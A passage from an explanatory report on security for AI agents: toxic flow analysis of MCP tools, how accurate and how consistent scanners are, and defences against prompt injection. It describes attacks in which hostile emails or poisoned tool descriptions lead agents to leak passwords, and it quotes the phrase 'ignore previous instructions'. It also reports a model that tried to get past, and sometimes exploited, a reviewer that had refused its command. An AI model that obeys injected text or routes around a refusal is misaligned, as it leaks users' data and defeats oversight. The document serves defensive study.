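4. It scores these paths so that users can deal with the worst first.

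According to Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, a path's score can reflect how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be, how much the agent can access and where the data would go. A path that could send a company's passwords to any web address would therefore rank above one that could reveal minor details to an internal system. The user can then remove a tool from the path or restrict what that tool can do.

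The analysis finds where an injection would do harm without having to recognise the injection. A scan can show that a malicious email might lead the assistant to leak a file before any such email arrives. This result doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email.

Invariant Labs also defines a destructive toxic flow, which needs only a source of untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money. Stopping the office assistant from sending email would not prevent this kind of flow.

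A path on the graph shows only that data could leak. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore requires a record of an actual run to confirm a leak, because labels can show that a source and a sink exist but not that data travelled between them.

In November 2025, Thoughtworks described toxic flow analysis as promising but still in its early stages. Thoughtworks later called it a primary technique for examining agents and strongly encouraged teams to use it for skills as well as MCP servers.

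### Counting the paths

Suppose a larger assistant has nine tools with one label each. Three bring in untrusted content from web pages, support tickets and a public forum. Four read private data from files, a calendar, a customer database and chat history. Two send data out, one by email and the other by posting to a web address. An attack needs one tool from each group, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths.

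A third sender would give each of the 12 pairs of source and reader another way out, making 36 paths. The table shows the effect of this and other changes to the original nine tools:

| Change | Untrusted sources | Private-data readers | Senders | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Add a sender | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Remove a reader | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Remove a source | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
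| Remove a sender | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Remove both senders | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a shell | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Add a shell and remove both original senders | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

Removing one sender halves the number of paths but may not halve the risk, because an attacker needs only one path. To block every path, the user has to remove or restrict every tool in one group. It makes sense to start with the senders, which are the smallest group here.

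A scanner looking for data leaks doesn't have to examine every combination of tools, though Invariant Labs argues that a full analysis does. Nine tools have 512 combinations, including the empty one, but any combination with all three labels contains at least one of the 24 paths. To detect the trifecta, the scanner only has to check that at least one tool has each label. The individual paths matter when the user is deciding what to change.

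A shell, which runs operating system commands, can download a web page, read a private file and upload the contents, so it has all three labels. A browser can have them too, if it can read strangers' pages, open accounts where the user is logged in and submit forms. Adding a shell to the nine tools creates 60 paths, including those that use the shell more than once. Even with both original senders removed, 20 paths remain, and one of them uses only the shell. Restricting the other tools therefore achieves little unless the user also restricts the shell, for example by running it where it can't reach private files or the internet.

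### Where the labels come from

Snyk Labs uses AI classifiers to label tools for MCP-Scan, according to its *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). Labels can also come from code, as in Huang and colleagues' mcp-sec-audit, which detects capabilities. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) used MCP servers' source code to generate lists of the permissions the servers need. They sent 96 of these lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes.

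The scanner misses real paths when it fails to label a tool. If it didn't label one of the two senders in the nine-tool example, its report would omit 12 of the 24 paths. If it labelled neither, the report would show no paths, though the attacker could still use all 24. The scanner can also raise false alarms by labelling a tool wrongly. If it labelled a harmless calculator as a third sender, it would report 12 paths that don't exist.

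Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, give some idea of how accurate such labels can be. A language model labelled 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, and three reviewers checked the results:

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Private data | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Sending data out | 81.1% | 99.6% |

Errors compound because a path depends on three labels. If one user's tools had these error rates, only about 60% of the reported paths would have three correct labels (0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811). By the same calculation, the scanner would still find about 95% of the real paths. The true accuracy may be lower, since the reviewers saw the model's answers and reasoning before deciding.

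A scanner can also miss a path that uses a tool it hasn't detected. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, could lead Cursor's agent to leak passwords or keys. Snyk Labs acknowledged that MCP-Scan would have missed this attack because it relied on tools built into Cursor, and the scanner covered only the servers that users had added. Snyk then introduced an option, off by default, to include the built-in tools.

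The right label can also depend on how a user has set up a tool. A file reader limited to a folder of published brochures doesn't expose private data, even though it may have the same description as an unrestricted one.

### How common the combinations are

Most measurements cover the tools people could install rather than the ones they have installed. In March 2026, munio's developers ran their open-source scanner on 763 public MCP servers and reported 7,425 toxic flows in about 350 of them (46%). Munio's definition of a toxic flow seems broader than the lethal trifecta, since its main example joins a file reader to a tool that makes web requests, without a separate source of untrusted content. The scan covered only servers that worked without a login, and the developers published no manual check of the flows.

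Zhao, Hou and colleagues found all three capabilities in only 2 of their 1,360 servers. They counted a capability only if they could confirm it by running the tool, which reduced the potentially risky tools from 5,666 to 1,062. This test is stricter than munio's, but it probably missed some servers, because about 30% required accounts or keys that were hard to get. They confirmed at least one of the three capabilities in 370 servers, so a user who installs several servers could easily end up with all three.

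*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied combinations of skills from ClawHub. Its scanner looked for ten risky combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 869 matched one of these on their own. The other 651 could form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs matched when the scanner combined the two skills' capabilities.

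Most of these matches were false alarms. Two language models and a human reviewer examined 200 of them, and the team estimated from this sample that 18.2% of all matches were real risks. The most common combination was file reading with network access, and only 2 of the 20 examined matches of this kind were real. The team roughly estimates that 4% of all the pairs were risky. The scanner didn't check whether a skill brings in untrusted content, so even a real match may lack one part of the trifecta.

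Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) covers the machines of nearly 10,000 developers. Just over half had MCP servers, and one in 12 of those developers had a high or critical finding. That figure includes problems other than toxic flows, such as prompt injection in tool descriptions. The developers had an average of 18 skills each, which would make 153 pairs. If Wang and colleagues' 4% applied to those pairs, about six would be risky, though people don't choose skills at random. The risk is probably greater for the heaviest users, some of whom had more than 80 MCP servers running at once, according to Snyk.

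A path doesn't guarantee that an attack will work. Zhao, Hou and colleagues built ten toolchains from real MCP tools, turned off user confirmation and attacked each ten times. Nine of the chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attacks succeeded. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a reader of work plans and a tool for naming music collections, an unlikely set for an agent to use together. In a separate test of a more natural combination, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most runs.

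### Why useful agents trigger the check

An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers, look up private records and send replies. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that OpenClaw also combines all three capabilities. In *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley thinks people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. If the check flags almost every useful agent, users learn little from a warning that the trifecta is present, and to follow Willison's advice to avoid it, they would have to give up much of what they wanted the agent for.

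This is a good objection to a simple yes-or-no warning, but the list of paths is more useful because it shows where to put approvals and permission limits. In the nine-tool example, requiring approval for the two sending tools would cover all 24 paths while letting the agent use its seven reading tools without interruption. The user would need to see the recipient and full contents of each message, and approval requests would have to be rare enough that the user kept reading them.

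Permission limits don't depend on the user's attention. If the assistant could email only colleagues, it could not email the stolen data to a stranger. To prevent the GitHub leak, Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. The agent could not then have read the public issue and opened a private repository in the same session. Snyk similarly recommends blocking only specific dangerous combinations of tools, which requires a guardrail to enforce the limits at run time.

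Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound restricts which files and networks each MCP server can use. They acknowledge that such limits can't prevent an attack that stays within a server's permissions. An email server has to contact the outside world, so limiting its network access wouldn't stop the agent from sending a private file to the wrong person.

These restrictions can be useful even when nobody is attacking. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 tasks and found that credentials crossed from one system to another while the agents were doing what users had asked. This happened because the tasks connected tools that read data to tools that wrote it elsewhere, so even a model that resists every injection could leak a password this way.

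Users also need to repeat the analysis whenever they add a tool. A developer who has restricted an agent's email tool to colleagues' addresses might later install a general web-request tool for testing. Instructions injected through any source of untrusted content could then make the agent send private data out through the new tool.

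## How reliable scan results are

A scanner's recall is the share of bad items it flags, its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. Each figure means little without the others. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Falco, a program that applies fixed rules to the behaviour of running software, on recordings of AI agents at work. Falco's default rules flagged every malicious session, which is perfect recall, but also flagged every harmless one.

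To calculate these figures, researchers need a set of items whose true status is already known. Such sets tend to be small or artificial. On a real marketplace, it is easier to run several scanners on the same items and see whether the results match.

### How often scanners agree

Koc and colleagues made this comparison for 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. They used results from VirusTotal, ClawHub's static rules and SkillSpector, which all feed into ClawHub's screening, and counted a result of "suspicious" or "malicious" as a flag. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills (48.7%), VirusTotal 5,225 (7.7%) and the static rules 4,434 (6.6%).

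The team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of skills that both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. An index of 0% means that two scanners never flagged the same skill, and 100% means that they flagged exactly the same ones. The static rules and SkillSpector both flagged 3,511 skills. Adding their totals counts those skills twice, so the number that at least one of them flagged is 4,434 + 32,856 − 3,511 = 33,779. The index is therefore 3,511 ÷ 33,779, or 10.4%, the highest of any pair:

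| Pair | Both flagged | At least one flagged | Jaccard index | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 33,779 | 10.4% | 2,160 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 34,795 | 9.4% | 2,545 |
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 9,073 | 6.5% | 343 |

The last column gives the overlap to expect if the two scanners in a pair chose independently. All three pairs overlapped only slightly more than that. Their Cohen's kappa values were between 0.045 and 0.082, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

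The Jaccard index overstates some of the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills as the static rules, so the index could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that they did. It flagged 79% of them, but some of that overlap would be expected by chance because it flags almost half of all skills. VirusTotal and the static rules are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, and VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that the static rules did.

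Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and just 468 by all three. SkillSpector raised 91% of the flags that no other scanner supported, so the 81.9% is largely due to SkillSpector warning far more often than the other two.

### Why scanners flag different skills

The three scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal is best at recognising known malware, the static rules match patterns in text and code, and SkillSpector, as ClawHub uses it, assesses what the instructions and declared capabilities would let an agent do.

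Scanners can disagree about a skill without any of them being wrong. For example, if a skill has a harmless SKILL.md but includes a known password-stealing program, VirusTotal may be the only scanner to flag it. If another skill contains no malware but lets the agent send messages from the user's accounts without making this clear, SkillSpector may be the only one to flag it.

A SkillSpector flag often means that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, not that anyone intends harm. SkillSpector gave warnings for 32.7% of the 41,743 skills that ClawHub judged clean. One of these skills connects an agent to a fitness tracker. It got the maximum risk score of 100 because it handles health data and account credentials, which it needs to do its job.

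Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 150 (72.8%) of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14 (6.8%). The pattern was reversed for the merely suspicious skills, of which SkillSpector flagged 75.3%. The team takes this as evidence that the two scanners detect different dangers. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all 14 of the others, so the data can't show whether it would have missed the 192.

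These comparisons also depend on ClawHub's automated verdicts. A language model gives each verdict after receiving the three scanners' results, so a scanner that agrees with the verdict may have helped to produce it. SkillSpector also uses a language model, which may share biases with the one that gives the verdicts. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" for this reason and ask others not to treat them as the truth.

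In 50 of the 206 cases, no scanner had flagged the skill, and ClawHub based its verdict on other information, such as the skill's origin and moderation history. Checking whether the scanners agreed would not have revealed these cases, and agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since two scanners can both be wrong about the same skill.

### How many attacks scanners catch

Researchers often measure recall by building the attacks themselves. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that assembled MCP servers from ready-made malicious and harmless parts. They generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and tested two scanners on them. They counted a detection only if the scanner identified the attack itself rather than an unrelated problem.

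MCP-Scan caught 4 of the 120 servers. All four had poisoned tool descriptions, the attack MCP-Scan was designed to find. Only ten servers belonged to that category, so its recall there was presumably 40%. It caught none of the others, most of which attacked through parts it didn't inspect, such as startup code.

Tencent's A.I.G, which reads source code, did much better with GPT-4o as its model. It caught 37 of 40 servers with the attack in the code for starting up or for handling tools, resources or prompts, but only 9 of 40 with the attack in the names and descriptions of those parts or of the server itself. A scan took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents. Zhao and colleagues found the results unstable because they depended on a language model. Both products have changed a lot since, so these results are a poor guide to the current versions.

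In a September 2026 study, King and colleagues tested a more recent product, version 4.8.1 of Cisco's MCP Scanner. They wrote malicious changes for 31 real MCP servers, then recorded an agent using the altered and unaltered versions. The scanner examined the tool list from each session using only its YARA rules, without the LLM judge or the cloud service. It flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, a recall of 15.9%.

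The scanner also flagged 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions. It was therefore slightly more likely to flag a session without a successful attack than one with one. About 38% of the sessions it flagged were malicious, compared with 39% of all sessions, so users could learn practically nothing from a flag about whether a session was malicious.

Much of the low recall came from 52 of the 82 malicious versions in the test, which changed what a server did without changing its tool list. For example, some secretly logged the user's requests, and others put instructions in a tool's results. No scanner that reads only descriptions could have caught these. The rules also missed poisoned descriptions whose wording they didn't cover.

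The false positive rate may make Cisco's scanner look less accurate than it is. The 1,140 sessions include some in which a malicious version of the server was present but the attack never took effect. If the scanner flagged a poisoned description in one of those sessions, the study counted a false alarm, though most users would have wanted the warning. The test also left out the LLM judge, so it measured the scanner as a new user might run it from Cisco's quick-start guide, rather than at its best.

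King and colleagues' own detectors did far better on the same sessions. The best one caught 98.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other sessions. But the best detectors had been trained on other examples of the same attacks. The detectors also analyse a record of what the agent has already done, so a user can't use them to decide whether to install a server in the first place.

Recall can differ greatly even between products from the same company. Cisco's separate scanner for skills detected 98.6% of the undisguised real-world malicious skills in Ji and colleagues' test. A recall figure applies only to the version, settings and attacks tested. *The Devil Wears Markdown* therefore treats Cisco's skill scanner as two entries, one with its language model and one without, and gives the exact code revision and the model's name.

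Nobody can measure recall on all the servers and skills that people use, because nobody knows how many of them are bad. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, makes this point about its own scanner. Its researchers inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, which gives some idea of how much it misses but not the total. Unit 42 reported five harmful skills that screening had not blocked, but individual cases like these don't show how often screening fails.

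### How often scanners raise false alarms

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, wrote a simple scanner that flags a description if it contains instruction-like wording or encoded text, or if it is longer than 500 characters. The scanner flagged nine (7.2%) of the 125 harmless descriptions they collected from ten MCP servers.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to tell the model which of two file readers to use. Such advice is useful, but it resembles an attack for the same reason that the "list_emails" description did. The scanner caught 20 of the study's 45 attack scenarios. The other 25 placed the malicious text outside the description or used wording that the patterns didn't cover. The check for instruction-like wording caught all 20 detected attacks. The checks for length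 and encoding caught no others and added three false alarms.

A false positive rate of 7.2% applies to each tool, so a user with many tools is likely to get a false alarm. With 20 harmless tools and independent errors, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.928²⁰, or about 78%. The real figure could be lower, since tools on the same server often have similar descriptions and their errors would tend to occur together.

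False alarms also distort estimates of how dangerous MCP servers are. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) collected 64,611 different servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. The scanners also often contradicted one another.

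One server can have several alerts, some right and some wrong, so half or more of the servers may still have had problems. But if nearly every server gets a warning, the warnings don't help anyone choose between them.

Other scans of MCP servers have produced very different figures. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, runs a scanner that puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Li and Gao's rules found vulnerable code in 833 of 67,057 servers, or about 1%. The scans covered different collections of servers, but the figures probably differ more because "risky" has no agreed meaning. Some scanners count any weakness in the code, however minor. In Schipper's data, one code pattern with the lowest severity accounts for 24,373 of 45,525 findings, so adding or removing a single rule could change the totals substantially.

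*Same Name, Different Server* reports that a reviewer checked 294 of one scanner's findings and confirmed 165, a precision of 56%. The reviewer counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the true precision may be somewhat higher. Only one person did the labelling, and a second reviewer might have disagreed.

Asking a language model to check the findings may remove many of them, but how many depends on the model. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent using Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers. A second agent using the same model removed the obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 438 (19%). The two models' answers alone can't establish whether Gemini reported many flaws that didn't exist or Haiku dismissed real ones. Trend Micro's researchers then reviewed the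 438 by hand.

### Why most flagged skills may be harmless

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a scanner has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, which would be better than most of the results above. Suppose also that ClawHub's verdicts are correct, so 206 of its 67,453 skills are malicious.

The scanner flags 90% of the 206 malicious skills, which is about 185. It also flags 5% of the other 67,247, which is about 3,362. Of the roughly 3,548 skills it flags, only 5.2% are malicious. The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of all items that are bad, is:

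precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [(recall × prevalence) + (false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))]

The next table changes one figure at a time. Its last row uses the proportion that Koi found on ClawHub in February 2026, before the marketplace began systematic screening.

| Malicious skills | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 of 67,453 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 206 of 67,453 | 100% | 5% | 6% |
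| 206 of 67,453 | 90% | 1% | 22% |
| 206 of 67,453 | 90% | 0.28% | 50% |
| 341 of 2,857 | 90% | 5% | 71% |

Catching every malicious skill would hardly improve the scanner's precision, because false alarms would still outnumber real detections by about 16 to one. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of its warnings to be correct, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 3 in every 1,000 harmless skills. Without either improvement, 71% of its warnings would have been correct in February, when malicious skills were far more common. Removing most of a marketplace's malware therefore makes an unchanged scanner's warnings less reliable.

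VirusTotal's results on ClawHub follow this pattern. Of the 5,225 skills it flagged, ClawHub judged 150 malicious (2.9%), 3,228 suspicious and 1,847 clean. Some of the suspicious skills may deserve the flag, but someone who took a flag as proof of malware would usually be wrong.

NVIDIA's claim that SkillSpector has a precision of about 87% is consistent with this, because the figure seems to refer to skills that are vulnerable in the broad sense. Such skills made up about a quarter of those in the SkillScan study, whereas malicious skills are far rarer.

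If a marketplace's reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 3,548 flagged skills, they would need about 590 hours to find the 185 malicious ones. This could be worthwhile for a marketplace with many users, but few individuals would investigate about 18 false alarms to find one real attack.

Clean results are more reliable. The same imaginary scanner would clear about 63,900 skills, of which about 21 would be malicious. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 327 to about 1 in 3,100. These figures are averages. A skill that a stranger has urged someone to install may be much more likely to be malicious than a typical one, so it may still pose a substantial risk after a clean result.

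### What a scan can establish

Some findings don't need probabilities. If a scanner reports that a description contains an invisible character, anyone can check, and the answer is yes or no. Other findings are estimates, and some questions are beyond any scan. The currency converter has examples of each:

| Question about the converter | What a scan can provide |
|---|---|
| Does the description contain invisible characters? | A fact |
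| Is the description the same as the one the user approved? | A fact |
| Does a public database list a flaw in one of its packages? | A fact |
| Is the description trying to manipulate the model? | An estimate |
| Does the converter need all the access it asks for? | An estimate |
| Did the developer intend any harm? | No direct evidence |
| What does the code on the developer's own server do? | No direct evidence |
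| What will the converter send back next Tuesday? | No direct evidence |

An accurate finding can still mislead a user who reads too much into it. For example, a package with no flaws listed in a database may have some that no one has discovered yet. Schipper, whose website tracks 74,101 MCP servers, separates findings based on a verifiable record from those that repeat another site's claim and those that a rule inferred. Verifiable records are scarce, as only 2,122 of the servers have a build attestation and most of the safety findings come from general rules about code.

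Whether a scan finding indicates a problem can depend on what the user wants. SkillSpector reported possible data exfiltration, meaning that data could leave the user's control, in 1,196 skills that ClawHub judged clean and 996 that it judged suspicious. A skill may legitimately send data out because the user asked it to, for example by summarising email and posting the summary to a chosen channel. Reports of dangerous code execution matched ClawHub's verdicts more closely, appearing in 302 clean skills and 1,327 suspicious ones, even though ClawHub had many more clean skills.

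A scan can't provide direct evidence of intent, because an instruction to upload backups reads the same whether an employer or a thief owns the server. It also can't inspect code on a publisher's own server or text that doesn't exist yet. In King and colleagues' collection, 2,068 of the 4,047 sessions involved no MCP server that a scanner could have inspected. The attacks in those sessions arrived through sources such as web pages, files and the agent's saved memory.

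Schipper also complains that dashboards show the same green mark whether a scanner found nothing or did not check the server. His site labels a server "insufficient evidence" if it would otherwise get a good grade but nobody has analysed its source code. In September 2026, 1,944 servers had this label. Scan results also go out of date. Together, the servers on his site averaged 3,657 new releases a day, and more than 20,000 of its grades were stale.

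A scan that finds nothing may be very weak evidence that a server is safe. Schipper's site searches tool definitions for words that suggest powerful permissions, and it found none on 82% of the servers whose tools it had collected. He warns that this shows only that a keyword search found no keywords. A user could easily take it to mean that those servers are harmless.

### The dispute over relying on scanners

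The security company Trail of Bits argues against relying on scanners, and researchers have passed malicious skills through several of them. Most recall tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can adapt to the defences in place. A scanner that catches 90% of last year's malware may therefore do much worse against someone determined to get past it.

The objection is strongest when a clean scan is the only protection a user's passwords have from an unknown skill. It is weaker when attackers are careless, as most probably are. Most of the malicious skills that Koi found in February came from one campaign that repeated the same trick hundreds of times. Screening can remove many skills like these with little effort, and attackers who have to work harder on each skill will probably publish fewer.

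Koc and colleagues, whose organisations make and use these scanners, agree that no single scanner should decide whether to allow a skill. They propose combining several that look for different dangers. They think running skills in a sandbox would give the most accurate evidence, but that it is expensive and hard to do for a whole marketplace. They also want users to see the evidence behind each verdict.

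Adding scanners helps only if there is a sensible way to combine their results. Suppose ClawHub had two of the imaginary scanners, each with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and their errors were independent. Blocking every skill that either scanner flagged would catch 99% of the malicious ones, but only 3% of the roughly 6,760 blocked skills would be malicious. Blocking only the skills that both scanners flagged would reduce the total to about 335, half of them malicious, but recall would fall to 81%.

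Both of these simple rules look worse with ClawHub's real scanners. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace, and still miss 50 of the 206 that ClawHub judged malicious. Blocking only the skills that all three scanners flagged would remove at most 468, and would miss at least 192 of the 206 because those have no SkillSpector result. This supports Koc and colleagues' decision to have a model weigh the evidence instead of counting flags, though it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are correct.

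The value of an extra layer also depends on how good it is. In King and colleagues' test, one of the detectors that analysed completed sessions caught 674 of the 731 attacks. Cisco's YARA rules examine different evidence, as advocates of layering recommend, but adding their flags to the detector's would have caught only eight more attacks and produced more false alarms. Adding the detector to Cisco's rules would have raised the number caught from 116 to 682.

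Both sides of the dispute agree that a clean scan does not prove a skill safe. They still disagree about how much a marketplace should let automated verdicts decide, though better data could narrow that disagreement. Koc and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of skills, with extra weight on cases where the scanners conflict. One candidate for labelling is "agent-tinman", a skill whose text includes the phrase "ignore previous instructions". VirusTotal detected something in it, but ClawHub rated it only suspicious and left the decision to a human reviewer.

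## How scanning fits with prompt injection defences

Even a perfect scanner would leave the office assistant open to prompt injection. Suppose a scan correctly identifies the poisoned currency converter and the user removes it. The assistant still has three legitimate tools, which read email, read files and send email. A stranger then sends an email telling the model to open the user's password file and send the contents to an outside address. The email reader passes the message to the model as designed, and if the model follows the instructions, it leaks the passwords using the remaining tools.

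Monday's report was accurate, and a new scan on Tuesday would give the same result because the tools haven't changed. A scan before use covers only text that exists when it runs. The scan could have warned that the three tools form a toxic flow, but stopping the email requires a defence that works while the agent is running.

### Where each defence acts

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort attacks on MCP systems by who is in the best position to stop them. They divide the system into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registries and supply chain. For each attack, they name the layer where someone could stop it earliest and a fallback layer. They found that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host, the network and the supply chain.

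The table below applies a simpler version of this idea to the routes injected text can take. "Text" means a defence can detect or resist the injected text, and "Action" means it can stop or limit what the agent does as a result.

| Defence | Tool description | Skill text | Tool result | Web page or email | Later change to a tool or skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan before use | Text | Text | – | – | Only if repeated |
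| Pinning | – | – | – | – | Detects the change |
| Model training | Text | Text | Text | Text | Text |
| Classifier on incoming text | Text, if the host includes it | Text, if the host includes it | Text | Text | Text, if the host includes it |
| Guardrail on tool calls | Action | Action | Action | Action | Action |
| Separating the plan from the data | Action, through policies only | Action, through policies only | Action | Action | Action, through policies only |
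| Permission limits and sandboxing | Action | Action | Action | Action | Action |
| User approval | Action | Action | Action | Action | Action |

Defences that act on the agent's actions cover every route because they can stop an agent from sending a password file to a stranger, whichever text led it to try. The table shows where a defence can act, not how often it succeeds. Rostamzadeh and colleagues' map has the same limit, since they didn't base it on how common the attacks are or how often the attacks work.

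### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give instructions different weight according to who wrote them. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy. The system's and developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from a third party, such as a web page, has no authority of its own. During training, the model gets tasks with conflicting instructions and scores higher for following the higher-ranked ones. When the assistant reads the hostile email, it should treat the request for passwords as part of the message and carry on with the user's task.

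This training needs a large supply of convincing attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model that generates attacks automatically. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used this approach to make Astra resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. The second goal matters because a model could get a perfect score for resistance by ignoring everything its tools returned, but it could not then do tasks that depend on those tools.

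In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate to about an eighteenth of what it had been. GPT-Red also generated the attacks in these tests, so Astra may do worse against attacks that are less like the ones it trained on. Nobody can list every possible attack, and training on known ones can't prove that a model will resist the rest.

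Ranking instructions by source works best when the source should have no influence over what the agent does, as with a stranger's email. It helps less with tool descriptions and skills, which need some authority to be useful. For example, it can't determine whether the agent should follow the presentation skill's instruction to upload backups.

A model's resistance to one kind of injection also does not reliably predict its resistance to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed their instructions directly, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content.

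### Classifiers on incoming text

A host can also have a separate model, called a classifier, score text before it reaches the agent. If the score is too high, the host can block the text, remove part of it or warn the user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes such classifiers as one of several layers of defence, between the training of the Gemini model and safeguards in the surrounding system. Microsoft has a similar product, Prompt Shields, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says it combines with spotlighting, a way of marking untrusted input to keep it apart from the user's instructions.

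On Tuesday, a classifier would have an advantage over Monday's scanner because it could read the email. A message that asks its reader to open a password file and send the contents to a stranger should get a high score, but a more polite message might not. If the sender claimed to be from the IT department and asked for a log file, the classifier would need information about whether the sender really worked there and whether the user had asked for help.

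False alarms are a bigger problem for a classifier than for a scanner, because the classifier runs all day and the scanner runs once, at installation. An assistant that reads 200 emails, web pages and tool results a day sends 73,000 texts a year through the classifier. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 73 harmless texts a year would trigger it, and the user may never receive a real attack in that time.

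The developer also has to keep the classifier up to date. Google looks for new attacks on Workspace products such as Gmail through internal and external programmes, including teams that simulate attackers, and uses what it learns to improve its defences. Antivirus companies have worked this way for decades, and they also miss some attacks.

### Proxies, gateways and guardrails

A proxy relays messages between the host and its MCP servers. A gateway does the same for many agents, usually for a whole company, and decides which calls to allow. Guardrails are the checks that a proxy or gateway applies to these messages.

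MCP-Scan's proxy mode ran continuously in the background and monitored every MCP message on the machine. According to Invariant Labs' documentation, the proxy could guard against attacks from sources such as websites and emails, which the scan did not examine. Its guardrails could check tool calls and responses for personal information and secrets, restrict particular tools, and apply the user's own rules.

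The proxy would have several chances to stop the attack in the hostile email. It could examine the message on its way from the email reader to the model. If the message got through and the model asked for the password file, the proxy could apply a rule that blocks access to it. If the model already had the passwords and tried to email them, the proxy could detect them in the outgoing message, or block the message because the recipient wasn't on an approved list.

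These checks differ a lot in strength. The rule about recipients works the same way however persuasive the email is. A search for secrets can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. An MCP proxy inspects only the traffic that passes through it, so it would offer no protection if the agent read the hostile text with a web browser built into the host.

A guardrail can also be a model. In Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model judges certain commands that the agent wants to run outside its sandbox. If the reviewer refuses a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests of what agents do next, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of Auto-review,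 whereas GPT-6 Astra did neither.

No attacker was involved in that test, which makes Sol's behaviour more worrying. A guardrail that just tells the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. The software around the agent has to keep blocking the agent's request, even if the agent rephrases it.

### Separating the plan from the data

Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. In 2023, Willison suggested using two models, one with access to tools and one that reads untrusted text but can't act. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed this idea into CaMeL, a system they presented in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

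Suppose the user tells the office assistant, "The auditors emailed this morning to say where they want the budget. Please send it to them." A stranger has sent a convincing fake of the auditors' email. It gives the stranger's own address and also contains an instruction to attach the password file. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program with four steps: find the auditors' email, extract the address, open the budget, and send the budget to the address.
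2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't read it.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools. Even if it accepts the instruction about the password file, it can't open the file, and the program contains no step that would.
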